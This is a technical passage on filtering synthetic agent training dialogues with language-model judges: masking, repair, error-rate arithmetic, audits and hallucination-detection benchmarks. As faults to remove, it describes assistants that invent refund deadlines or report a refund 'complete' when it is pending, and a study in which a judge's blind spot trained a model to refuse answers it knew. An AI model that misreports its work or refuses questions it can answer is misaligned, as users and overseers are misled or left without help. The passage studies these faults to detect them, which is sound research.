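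The pipeline turns each accepted response, together with everything that came before it, into a separate training sample, so 40,161 synthetic dialogues became 163,180 samples. The second stage is useful only because the first judge assesses general quality. If that judge reliably rejected every dialogue with a fault, there would be nothing left to mask.

### When is masking unsafe?

A masked message stays in the conversation. In the formula above, $x_{<i}$ includes every earlier message, whether or not the model trains on it, and ToolMind's samples also keep the full earlier context. The model therefore learns how to continue after the faulty message.

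If an assistant makes a bad call, receives an error and tries again correctly, masking the bad call lets the model learn the recovery without learning the mistake. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason for masking.

Masking a false claim becomes unsafe when later messages rely on it. Suppose the developer masks the assistant's promise that the refund will arrive "within three days". The user replies, "Great, so I'll have it by Friday", and the assistant answers, "Yes, by Friday". The judge may accept that answer because a user message now appears to support it. Training on it would teach the model to confirm a deadline the assistant made up.

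In the refund dialogue, the assistant also promises $84.50 and later gives a total of $79.20 without mentioning the change. Even if the last message were otherwise sound, masking only the promise would train the model to switch figures without explanation. A message that admitted the mistake and corrected it would be a much better training example.

One remedy is to train only on the part of the dialogue before the first unsupported claim. This loses more data but removes the claim from every training context. Another remedy is to ask the judge whether any later message depends on the masked one, and drop the dialogue if so.

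Meta treats hallucinations differently from other mistakes. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) is a model for running agents on personal computers, and the company's report describes three filters for its synthetic data:

1. Deterministic checks remove dialogues with unmet goals, incoherent text or duplicated entries, among other faults.
2. Masking excludes undesirable steps from training, including bad tool calls and bad memory searches, even when the agent achieved its goal.
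3. A judge checks grounding, and the pipeline removes the whole dialogue if it contains a hallucination, a false success or an outcome that the agent did not validate.

This division makes sense because a bad search usually leaves an accurate record of poor results, which later messages can safely build on, while a hallucination leaves a false statement in the conversation. An invented argument is both a bad tool call and a hallucination, and Meta does not specify how it handles that case.

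### Repairing and judging again

Repair can save a dialogue by removing a false claim that masking would leave in its context. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) scores examples of tool use, repairs the poor ones, and trains on the repaired examples along with those that were already good.

*RODS* describes repair in more detail. It creates new practice tasks for an agent during reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks and receives rewards for its results. Each task contains user requests and the tool calls that should answer them, with no assistant prose. The pipeline first uses code to rerun every call from the starting state, confirm that every function is in the tool list, and reject very long argument values.

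A judge then explains its reasoning and accepts or rejects the task. Among other things, it checks that each request matches its tool calls and that the argument values fit the simulated environment. If the judge rejects a task, the pipeline uses another prompt to determine whether the user's request or the calls are at fault. It drops tasks with faulty calls immediately. If the request is at fault, the pipeline rewrites it once and sends the task back to the judge. If the judge rejects the task again, the pipeline drops it.

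Rewriting only the request is a cautious choice, because the calls have already run and changing one could invalidate everything after it. Preventing errors seems to matter more than repairing them. About 63% of tasks pass the judge, but only about 12% did without an earlier step that writes all the user's requests together as one coherent story.

Every extra attempt also gives a faulty dialogue another chance to pass. Suppose a judge misses 20% of faulty dialogues, and every new version is also faulty. With one repair, as in *RODS*, the chance that a faulty version passes is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Liang and colleagues allow up to three regenerations, which would raise it to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. Both figures assume the judge's errors are independent, and they are worst cases because a good rewrite should remove the fault. They are still a good reason to limit the number of attempts, and to use one model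 to write the repair and another to judge it.

### The refund dialogue under three rules

Under the any-failure rule, the developer drops the whole dialogue, because one unsupported claim is enough and this dialogue has several. The table shows what happens to each part if the developer uses masking or repair instead, assuming the judge finds every fault.

| Part of the dialogue | Masking by message | Repair |
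|---|---|---|
| The promise of $84.50 within three days | In the context, but not trained on | Becomes "Let me look up that order" |
| The email address in the tool call | In the context, but not trained on | The user supplies the address in the request |
| The $79.20 total | Not trained on, because it shares a message with false claims | Kept |
| "The refund is complete" | Not trained on | Becomes "The refund is pending" |
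| The store credit | Not trained on | Deleted |

Masking doesn't help here either, because the promise, the tool call and the last message each contain a fault. A developer could mask individual sentences and keep the one with the total, but the model would then learn to write that sentence after a promise of a different amount.

Repair produces a usable dialogue. The new user message gives the email address a source, and the other changes affect only the assistant's prose, so the pipeline doesn't need to run the tool again. It must still judge the whole dialogue again, in case a rewrite introduced a new claim. If the user had thanked the assistant for the store credit, the pipeline would have to rewrite that message too.

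If the store credit were the only fault in a dialogue with 23 assistant messages, the any-failure rule would still drop the whole dialogue, while masking would keep 22 messages. If the credit appeared in the last message, no later message could rely on it, so masking would be safe and take less work than repair.

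## What do a filter's mistakes leave in the data and take out of it?

Under any rejection rule, a filter will keep some faulty dialogues and drop some sound ones. Three numbers determine how many faulty dialogues remain: the share that are faulty before filtering (*p*), the filter's recall (*r*) and its false rejection rate (*f*). Out of everything the generator wrote, the filter keeps a share *p*(1 − *r*) that is faulty and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) that is sound. The faulty share of the kept data is therefore

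$$q = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 dialogues, with *p* = 0.20, *r* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Kept | 60 | 760 | 820 |

The filter keeps 82% of the dialogues, and about 7.3% of those (60 of 820) are faulty.

Better recall improves the kept data much more than fewer false rejections do. If recall rises from 70% to 85%, the faulty share of the kept data falls from 7.3% to 3.8%. If the false rejection rate halves instead, that share falls only to 7.1%.

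Recall means little without the false rejection rate, though. If the two are equal, the filter rejects faulty and sound dialogues equally often, so it shrinks the dataset without making it any cleaner. Mohammadi found this in a judge that saw only the user's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with planted faults, depending on the type of fault. But these four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text as it would have for fault-free runs, and its apparent recall was just its false rejection rate.

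### Why a rejection rate says little

Many papers report only how much data the filter removed. Xu and colleagues, for example, say that GEM's judge removed about 10% of dialogues. The rejection rate is

$$R = pr + (1-p)f$$

and very different filters can produce the same value:

| Filter | Faulty before | Recall | False rejection rate | Rejected | Faulty share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
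| Perfect | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Weak | 30% | 25% | 3.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Random | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The weak filter rejects 10% of the dialogues. Faulty dialogues make up 7.5 points of that, which is a quarter of all the faulty ones, and sound dialogues make up the other 2.5. The 90% it keeps still includes 22.5 points of faulty dialogues. GEM's 10% is consistent with any of these rows.

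A developer who has measured *r* and *f* on a labelled sample can work backwards from the rejection rate to the original share of faulty dialogues:

$$p = \frac{R - f}{r - f}$$

The formula comes from epidemiology, where it corrects for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. For the weak filter it gives (10 − 3.6) / (25 − 3.6), or 30%.

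*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unreliable when the judge barely separates faulty dialogues from sound ones. If the weak filter's false rejection rate could be anywhere from 2% to 5%, the estimate of *p* would range from 35% down to 25%. For a filter with 95% recall, the same uncertainty would move the estimate only from 8.6% to 5.6%. The labelled sample also has to resemble the data being filtered, because a judge's error rates may differ from one generator's dialogues to another's.

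### Auditing both piles

To measure a filter's mistakes, people need to label random samples of both the accepted and the rejected dialogues. The accepted sample is enough to estimate how much of the kept data is faulty. Estimating recall and the false rejection rate requires both samples and the total numbers of accepted and rejected dialogues.

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, published enough to do this calculation. Their pipeline at Apple generates agent dialogues with simulated tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each completed dialogue three times, and the majority verdict decides. Annotators applied the same criteria to 100 accepted and 100 rejected dialogues, and disagreed with the judge on 8 of the accepted ones and 2 of the rejected ones. The paper sums this up as 95% agreement, but the accepted pile was much larger than the rejected one, so each sample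 has to be scaled up separately:

| Pile | Dialogues | Faulty in sample of 100 | Estimated faulty | Estimated sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 13,506 | 8 | 1,080 | 12,426 |
| Rejected | 5,176 | 98 | 5,072 | 104 |

By this estimate, about a third of the dialogues were faulty before filtering. The judge caught 82% of those (5,072 of 6,152) and wrongly rejected 0.8% of the sound ones (104 of 12,530). Without scaling the two samples, estimated recall would have been 92%.

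These estimates are still rough. With 8 faults in 100 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for the faulty share of the kept data runs from about 4% to 15%, and recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. A sample can also contain no faults when the kept data does. If the true faulty share is *q*, the chance of drawing 100 dialogues without a fault is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *q* is about 3%. A developer who finds no faults in 100 accepted dialogues could therefore have about 300 faulty ones in a dataset of 10,000. Lowering that limit from 3% to 1% takes about 300 labeled dialogues, all without faults.

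An audit also misses any fault that its criteria leave out. Lee and colleagues' judge assessed whether the agent had solved the task. In a separate check, another model examined all 26,716 simulated tool responses in 1,000 successful dialogues and found 4% invalid. That is about one per dialogue on average, although the invalid responses may be concentrated in a few dialogues. A dialogue can pass the first check and fail the second if the agent responds sensibly to tool responses that contradict each other.

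Annotators should label the dialogues without seeing the judge's verdict, which might influence them. *ANCHOR* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, used this kind of blind labeling on 100 dialogues. The annotators agreed with the judge on 87% of them (95% interval: 79.0% to 92.2%). The sample seems to come only from accepted dialogues. If so, about 13% of the kept data was faulty by the annotators' standard, though the paper describes most of the disagreements as borderline. A sample of accepted dialogues can't show how many sound ones the filter threw away.

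Another option is to run the filter without letting it drop anything. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) tested a filter that stops a model partway through a bad answer to a maths or science question. The researchers let every answer finish, recorded whether the filter would have stopped it, and compared that with the pipeline's final checks. Across four benchmarks, the filter would have stopped 2.4% to 4.2% of good answers and missed 6.4% to 9.0% of bad ones. This method measures both error rates directly. However, the final checks were also automatic, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes that the filter and the checks shared.

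### What do published validations establish?

Most published checks of a filter are weaker than a two-pile audit, and a similar-looking percentage can mean quite different things.

The two judges in *From Procedures to Permissions* agreed on 91 of 100 dialogues, which were sampled before filtering and so include both ones the filter would accept and ones it would reject. The agreement supports the paper's claim that the choice between these two judges doesn't affect most decisions, but it doesn't show that either judge is accurate. One judge must be wrong in each of the nine disagreements, so their error rates add up to at least 9%. The total could be much higher, because both could have accepted the same invented claim in any of the other 91 dialogues. Two judges would also agree about 55% of the time if each accepted dialogues at random at 65%, the acceptance rate of the project's own filter.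 Recall and the false rejection rate can't be calculated from this comparison without human labels.

*Probe to Act* (2026), which trains web-browsing agents, has a better reference. It compared its judge with code that tests whether a browsing task actually succeeded, and the two agreed 83.0% of the time. However, a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake that affect the data very differently. If a fifth of the dialogues are faulty, both of these hypothetical filters are 83% accurate:

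| Recall | False rejection rate | Share of data kept | Faulty share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 97% | 17.5% |
| 95% | 20% | 65% | 1.5% |

The first barely filters at all. The second produces much cleaner data but throws away a fifth of the sound dialogues.

Accuracy also depends on how many faults the test contains. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% accuracy for a judge that checks whether a simulated tool responded correctly to a call. The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, which came from two very different tests.

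The first had 200 cases, some correct and the rest with deliberately mismatched calls and responses, and the judge made only three mistakes. This is good evidence that it can spot planted errors. But the team had refined the judge on handmade examples of similar errors, and errors that arise naturally may be subtler.

The other 498 cases were ordinary responses that a program could grade. About 98% of them were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have made about 10 mistakes. The actual judge made 15. Castellani and colleagues describe nine of these as "overly strict" rather than genuine errors, but a filter would still have discarded those nine responses. The test is a weak measure of recall because it contained so few incorrect responses. Neither test required the judge to find an unsupported claim in an assistant's reply.

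Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, come closer to measuring recall on natural faults. They used Llama 3.1 70B to filter a test set of question-answer pairs about two technical manuals. The model rated each pair from 1 to 10, and they dropped every pair rated below 10. People had independently found 24 of 100 sampled pairs ill-formed, and the filter removed about 71% of those 24.

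That figure measures recall against human labels, but it is based on only 24 faulty pairs, and its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 85%. The faults were vague or incomplete questions and answers, which may be easier or harder to detect than an invented refund deadline.

Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many sound pairs the filter removed, but their totals allow a rough estimate. The filter cut the full set from 2,694 pairs to 1,867. If the fault rates that people found for each manual held across the full set, about 760 pairs were ill-formed, and the filter removed about 540 of them. It removed 827 pairs in total, so the other 290 or so must have been sound. Keeping only perfect scores therefore removed about 15% of all the sound pairs, a substantial loss that the 71% figure alone doesn't show. These sound pairs were about a third of everything the filter removed. By the same estimate,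 about 12% of the pairs it kept were still ill-formed.

### What else do false rejections remove?

If false rejections fell evenly across the data, developers could generate more dialogues to replace the lost ones. Some filters reject too many sound dialogues even for that, and Braun switched off a judge because of its false positives. A judge does more harm when it consistently rejects one kind of sound dialogue. For example, a judge that accepted only figures copied word for word from a tool response would remove every dialogue in which the agent adds up an order, so the model would have no examples of this to learn from.

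Long and complicated dialogues are the most obvious candidates for this kind of loss. Lee and colleagues published the mix of tasks before and after their pipeline:

| Apps needed for the task | Share of tasks | Share of kept dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57% | 74% |
| Two | 29% | 20% |
| Three | 14% | 6% |

The share of tasks with three apps fell by more than half. The judge caused only part of this drop, because the pipeline also discards dialogues when the agent runs out of steps or the simulated tools fail. Many of the judge's rejections were probably correct, since agents make more mistakes on complicated tasks. Even a perfect filter would reduce the share of hard dialogues. If 10% of easy dialogues and 50% of hard ones are faulty, removing exactly the faulty ones reduces the hard dialogues from 20% of the data to about 12%. To find out whether the judge is biased against hard dialogues,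 a developer has to check how many of the rejected hard ones were sound.

Other evidence is more reassuring. The share of tasks that Lee and colleagues' generator labelled "hard" barely changed, from 37% to 38%. Castellani and colleagues' filter removed about 14% of their simulated tools, but the average number of arguments per tool rose from 5.02 to 5.13, so it did not favour simple tools. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) dropped about a quarter of its question-answer pairs on German law and reports that this did not suppress its rarer question types. *From Procedures to Permissions* says that its filter didn't concentrate the data in one area, but it shows the mix of dialogues only after filtering, so readers can't tell what changed.

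A filter can also remove honest reports of failure, which are worth keeping. In one rejected example from that project, the agent had to schedule social media posts, but the service refused its login. The agent wrote a report with no scheduled posts and recorded that the run was blocked. The judge failed it for not producing the requested campaign. That verdict follows from a criterion about finishing the task, but in a hallucination filter it would be a false rejection, because the agent had invented nothing.

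A filter also discards good material when it correctly rejects a dialogue. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 dialogues in which coding agents had failed their task, and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. The main argument for masking is that it keeps the sound steps in such dialogues.

### When the judge has a blind spot

The clearest evidence that selective rejections can harm a model comes from reinforcement learning, where the judge's verdicts determine the model's rewards. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

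One judge, on a strict setting, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that weren't in its training data, the trained Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. It still answered almost all the questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

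To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, they then used a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on those 12 of the 750 training questions. The model refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when they accepted all 12 answers and 90% when they rejected all 12.

A filter would probably have a weaker effect, because it only removes examples, whereas Yue and Vance's training rewarded the model for refusing. But if a judge rejects dialogues in which the assistant adds up an order and accepts those in which it says it can't, the kept data could likewise teach the model to decline. No one seems to have tested this with agent dialogues.

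They also found that using several judges didn't help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. Overall statistics didn't reveal the problem either. Models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with an equivalent number of random rejections, even though the judges' rejections had removed most of one category.

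Making a judge stricter can also create a blind spot. With the same judge on its default setting, the model lost none of the former capitals, but the judge accepted many wrong answers. A developer who tightens a filter to catch more hallucinations should recheck what it rejects.

Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections of correct answers by category before training. For agent dialogues, a developer could collect dialogues that people have confirmed are sound and group them by features such as length, failed tool calls, calculated totals and number of tools. If the judge rejects most of one group, generating more of it won't help much. At 11 rejections in 12, the developer would have to generate a dozen sound dialogues to keep one, so fixing the judge's prompt would be better.

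## How many hallucinations do judges catch?

In the tests closest to filtering agent dialogues, capable general-purpose models catch roughly 60% to 97% of faulty examples, but they often also flag between a sixth and a half of the sound ones. Small models trained for the job can do much better on data that resembles their training data. Few researchers publish both error rates, but readers can often calculate them from the published scores.

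None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. The newest judges with published results, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were available by May, and many other scores are from much older models.

### Errors planted in replies

ToolHACE, which Ivanov and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether a detector can find faults in the reply an assistant writes after a tool runs. It has 48,741 examples, 11,606 of them for testing. Each example has one of five labels: correct, answer mismatch (a contradiction), overgeneration (unsupported content), missing tool (an action that no tool can perform) or undergeneration (an omission).

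The sound examples come mostly from ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use dialogues. The faulty ones came about in three ways:

1. GPT-OSS-120B edited a sound example, for instance by adding an unsupported sentence.
2. Code changed the tool response and left the reply alone. In one case the tool now returns a different colour code from the one in the reply.
3. Four small models wrote new replies to 2,500 of the dialogues and made their own mistakes. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.7, labelled these, and GPT-4o reviewed the replies that both had flagged, plus a sample of their disagreements.

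Ten people then checked 500 examples. They agreed with 97% of the "correct" and "undergeneration" labels, 96% of the mismatch labels, 93% of the overgeneration labels and 90% of the missing-tool labels. Many of the disputed "correct" replies ended with an offer of further help, which some annotators considered unsupported.

Planted errors can come with clues that have nothing to do with whether a claim is supported. In the first version of the data, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like...", so a detector could have found them by looking for that phrase. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the sentences and added similar offers to examples without errors, along with a tool that could carry out each offer. Overgenerated replies were also longer than sound ones, so they copied some of the overgenerated replies word for word and changed the tool response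 to support them. Anyone who plants errors to test a filter should look for similar clues.

GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM 5.2 reviewed the test examples, and Ivanov and colleagues kept those that at least two of the three accepted. This reportedly removed 9.4% of the examples, but the judges rejected only 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% respectively, so at most 3.5% could have had two rejections. Either something else removed the rest, or the rejection rates are wrong.

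The results are in F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged replies that are really faulty). For one type of fault, with *N* faulty replies and *C* sound ones, F1 depends on recall *r* and the false rejection rate *f*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2rN}{rN + fC + N}$$

We can check that the published scores follow this formula, because one of the tested detectors flagged almost every reply. The formula gives it an F1 of 31.3% for mismatches and 46.9% for overgeneration, which are the scores in the paper. The scores for three types of fault and for sound replies then make four equations, enough to recover the recall for each type and the share of sound replies wrongly flagged:

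| Detector | Mismatches caught | Overgeneration caught | Missing tools caught | Sound replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 90% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 97% | 97% | 92% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 83% | 81% | 56% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 96% | 99% | 98% | 3% |

The prompted models caught nearly all the faulty replies, but a filter built on them would discard about a third of the sound ones. This may be partly because the prompt instructs the model to flag unsolicited offers, and the sound examples include offers that the assistant could have carried out. The prompt also specifies that this kind of fault is almost always at the very end of the reply, a hint that a judge reading ordinary dialogues would not have.

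RAGTruth is a collection of errors in answers based on documents. A detector trained on it flagged far fewer sound replies but missed almost half of the missing-tool faults, which RAGTruth doesn't contain. A model with only two billion parameters got excellent results when trained on ToolHACE itself. However, its training examples were made with the same editing methods as the test examples, so it may have partly learned to recognise those methods.

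On omissions, which are scored separately, the prompted models had F1 scores between 38% and 58%, and the fine-tuned model had 93%. The paper's text contradicts this table by describing even the fine-tuned models as weak on omissions. The text also says adding worked examples to the prompt sharply reduced the models' ability to locate errors, but the table shows changes of about two points or less.

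### One altered turn in a whole dialogue

A ToolHACE detector assesses only one reply, whereas *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) tests judges on whole dialogues in English and Chinese. The test dialogues began as public agent dialogues. A language model altered one turn in each, then revised the later turns so that the conversation still made sense. The altered turn could contain a planning fault (the agent invents a premise), a tool-use fault (it makes up a tool or an argument) or a perception fault (it misreports a result). In one perception fault, a database returns an author with ID 5 and the agent reports ID 8.

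Fourteen models judged a balanced set of sound and altered dialogues. On the English dialogues, GPT-5.4 was right 72.4% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 65.8%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.8%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On the Chinese dialogues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6%, and most of the others were close to 50%.

Recall was much better than these accuracies suggest. Averaged over the models, it was 84% for perception faults, 82% for tool-use faults and 73% for planning faults. When half the dialogues are sound, accuracy *a* and recall *r* determine the false rejection rate:

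$$f = 1 + r - 2a$$

With a recall of about 80%, the average model must have flagged about 44% of sound dialogues if the recall figures cover only English, or 61% if they cover both languages. A filter that discarded sound dialogues at either rate would be very wasteful.

Some of those flags may have been correct. The researchers treated the original dialogues as free of hallucinations, but their sources include ToolBench-style examples, and an audit by Iskander and colleagues suggested that about a third of ToolBench examples had a faulty argument. Some of the planted faults are doubtful too. People who checked samples of the agent data considered 92% of the English alterations and 84% of the Chinese ones valid. In one "subtle" planning fault, an agent decides to search an Australian actor's Australian films first, which many readers would call a reasonable guess.

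Average recall can also hide a serious weakness. In Mohammadi's refund-desk tests, Qwen2.5-14B, told to check every step, caught all 50 invented product codes and flagged none of the 100 sound runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises added to the final reply. Of the four different promises used, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. A developer who had tested with that one promise alone would have measured perfect recall. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same instructions, flagged all 100 sound runs.

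### Errors that agents made themselves

Researchers can label planted errors reliably because they know where the errors are, but people have to find natural errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 dialogues for *AgentHallu* from seven agent systems built mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Annotators found that 443 of the dialogues ended in a wrong answer because of a hallucination, and marked the step responsible in each.

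The paper reports accuracy, along with recall and F1 scores that appear to be averages over the faulty and sound classes. On that reading, we can separate the two error rates, and the results reproduce the published F1 scores:

| Judge | Faulty dialogues caught | Sound dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest recall, but both it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flag about half of the sound dialogues. GPT-5 is the best judge of the three, although it misses more than a third of the faulty dialogues.

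Judges would probably do better on ordinary data than these figures suggest. Before the annotation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge every dialogue, and discarded those on which all four agreed. That removed the easy cases, along with any on which all four gave the same wrong verdict. Lee and colleagues at Apple audited a sample of a pipeline's ordinary output, and their results imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 82% of faulty dialogues and rejected under 1% of sound ones.

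AgentHallu also uses "hallucination" to mean more than an unsupported claim. It counts a dialogue as faulty if the final answer differs from the reference answer, so the faults include mistakes in arithmetic and scientific reasoning. A judge may recognise that every claim about the tool responses is accurate and still miss an error in physics.

*MIRAGE-Bench* comes closer to testing whether an agent's claims are supported. It froze agents at moments when they were likely to invent something and asked a model for the next action. In one case, a colleague asks a question the agent's context doesn't answer, and the agent replies "1-2 weeks". A judge then classified each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated, using a prompt written for that kind of situation.

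On 160 human-labelled actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89.5% of the hallucinated ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.6% and o4-mini 78.9%. Across all three classes, each model agreed with the human labels only about 76% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the judges mistook a faithful action for a hallucination. When o4-mini repeated its judgments with some randomness in its output, 15% to 18% of its verdicts changed, so a borderline dialogue might pass on one run and fail on another.

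### Do planted errors predict performance on natural ones?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* also tested its fourteen judges on the AgentHallu dialogues. If planted errors were a good substitute for natural ones, the judges that did well on one set should have done well on the other.

The correlation between the two sets was 0.87 for recall but only 0.17 for accuracy, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with fourteen models. The researchers conclude that planted errors can be a useful proxy, but the high correlation for recall may only mean that some judges flag more of everything. The planted test was a poor guide to how well a judge separates faulty dialogues from sound ones, which is what a developer choosing a judge needs to know.

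Planted errors can also differ from natural ones in how often each type occurs. In ToolHACE, omissions were the most common mistake that small models made on their own, at 33%, but they made up only 22% of the synthetic errors in the same comparison. Unsupported additions made up 30% of the natural mistakes and 35% of the synthetic ones. These shares are approximate because language models, not people, labelled the natural mistakes. Still, they suggest that a judge with high recall on planted additions could do noticeably worse on real output.

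Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on altered dialogues improved their results on other altered dialogues, but their performance on AgentHallu fell. Developers should test a fine-tuned judge on naturally occurring faults in dialogues from the generator it will filter.

### A judge trained on tool-use dialogues

In *Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B into a judge, Tool-Verifier-7B, specifically to filter synthetic dialogues.

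The training examples were dialogues from a simulated shop, labelled using two automatic checks. A program ran the agent's tool calls and compared the resulting database with the correct one, and a group of language models checked the conversation step by step. Dialogues that passed both checks were labelled sound, and those that failed both were labelled faulty. Dialogues with split results, which were probably the hardest to classify, were left out of training.

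To test the judge, three annotators with PhDs in engineering labelled 165 dialogues, 60 of them sound and 105 faulty. The dialogues averaged 19 turns. Each judge ruled five times on each dialogue, and the majority decided. Sun and colleagues treat a sound dialogue as the "positive" result, so the recall in their paper is the share of sound dialogues kept. The table converts their counts to the rates that matter for a filter, and adds the share of kept data that would be faulty if a fifth of the dialogues were faulty beforehand:

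| Judge | Faulty dialogues caught | Sound dialogues rejected | Faulty share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41% | 20% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| Tool-Verifier-7B | 81% | 28% | 6% |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B rejected faulty and sound dialogues at almost the same rate, so it barely filtered. After training, it caught more faults than GPT-4o but also rejected more sound dialogues. The rates for Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o are approximate because their published counts don't match the stated 60 sound and 105 faulty dialogues. With only 60 sound dialogues, the measured false rejection rate of 28% could reflect a true rate from about 18% to 41%.

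Xu and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-32B, to filter GEM. Its results here don't carry over directly, because the prompt and dialogues were different, but they are a reason to doubt that a single verdict from this model catches nearly every fault.

This benchmark also includes faults other than hallucinations. In one dialogue, the assistant changes a customer's order without first listing the changes and asking for a "yes". Qwen2.5-72B accepted the dialogue because the customer seemed happy, while Tool-Verifier-7B rejected it for the missing confirmation. The published results don't separate faults like this from unsupported claims, so the 81% doesn't measure how many hallucinations the judge catches.

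### Skipped steps and wrong procedures

*DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) calls it procedural hallucination when an assistant skips, repeats or replaces a required step, even if everything it says is plausible. Some of these errors overlap with premature results. In one example, a user who wants to view an apartment gives a name, and the assistant replies "Your viewing is booked!" without asking which apartment.

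They had Gemma4-31B play both the user and the assistant in 2,134 sound dialogues. They then replayed each one up to a chosen turn and gave the assistant a hidden instruction to depart from the procedure. With four types of fault and four starting points, this produced 16 faulty versions of every dialogue. Five open models judged a test set drawn from these, first without the written procedure and then with it:

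| Judge | Caught, without procedure | Sound flagged, without procedure | Caught, with procedure | Sound flagged, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% | 20% | 97% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 83% | 30% | 97% | 54% |
| Gemma4-31B | 73% | 10% | 93% | 30% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 78% | 12% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 18% | 94% | 21% |

Giving the judges the procedure helped them catch more faults, but it also raised every model's false rejection rate. GPT-OSS-20B flagged almost everything when it had the procedure. A judge given the procedure may treat any harmless departure from it as a fault.

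Asking about a specific fault worked much better than asking a general question. In a separate check of the whole collection, Burdisso and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B the procedure and a description of one fault, and asked whether that fault occurred. The model answered yes for 84% of the faults that were present, and for only 2% of sound dialogues paired with a decoy description. Given the procedure and a general question, the same model had flagged 54% of sound dialogues.

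The two results come from different selections of dialogues. Someone running a filter also doesn't know in advance which fault to ask the judge about, but could ask about each likely fault in turn. This would take more judge calls and produce more false alarms. Ten independent questions, each wrongly flagging 2% of sound dialogues, would flag about 18% of them in total, still far fewer than 54%.

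A much simpler detector also did well without using a language model as judge. Burdisso and colleagues grouped messages by their function, such as asking for a name, and used sound dialogues to learn which functions usually follow one another. The detector flagged unlikely sequences, which caught 93% to 95% of faulty dialogues but also flagged 12% to 16% of sound ones. It would miss an invented refund amount, since a message with the wrong amount has the same function as one with the right amount.

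### Finding the faulty turn

Judges are much worse at finding the faulty message in a dialogue than at deciding whether the dialogue contains one. This limits masking and repair, which depend on finding the message, but not filters that drop the whole dialogue.

On AgentHallu, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the responsible step in 41% of faulty dialogues, the best result of the thirteen models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each identified it in about 33%. For faults in tool use, such as wrong arguments and missing calls, five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%, and GPT-5 scored 4.9%. People also found the task hard. Annotators initially agreed on whether a dialogue was faulty 98.9% of the time, but on which step was responsible only 77.9% of the time.

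Judges did better when researchers had planted the fault. On the altered English dialogues in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the correct turn in 76% of the faulty dialogues it had flagged, and GPT-5.4 in 73%. These rates are higher than the AgentHallu figures partly because they leave out the faulty dialogues that the models missed.

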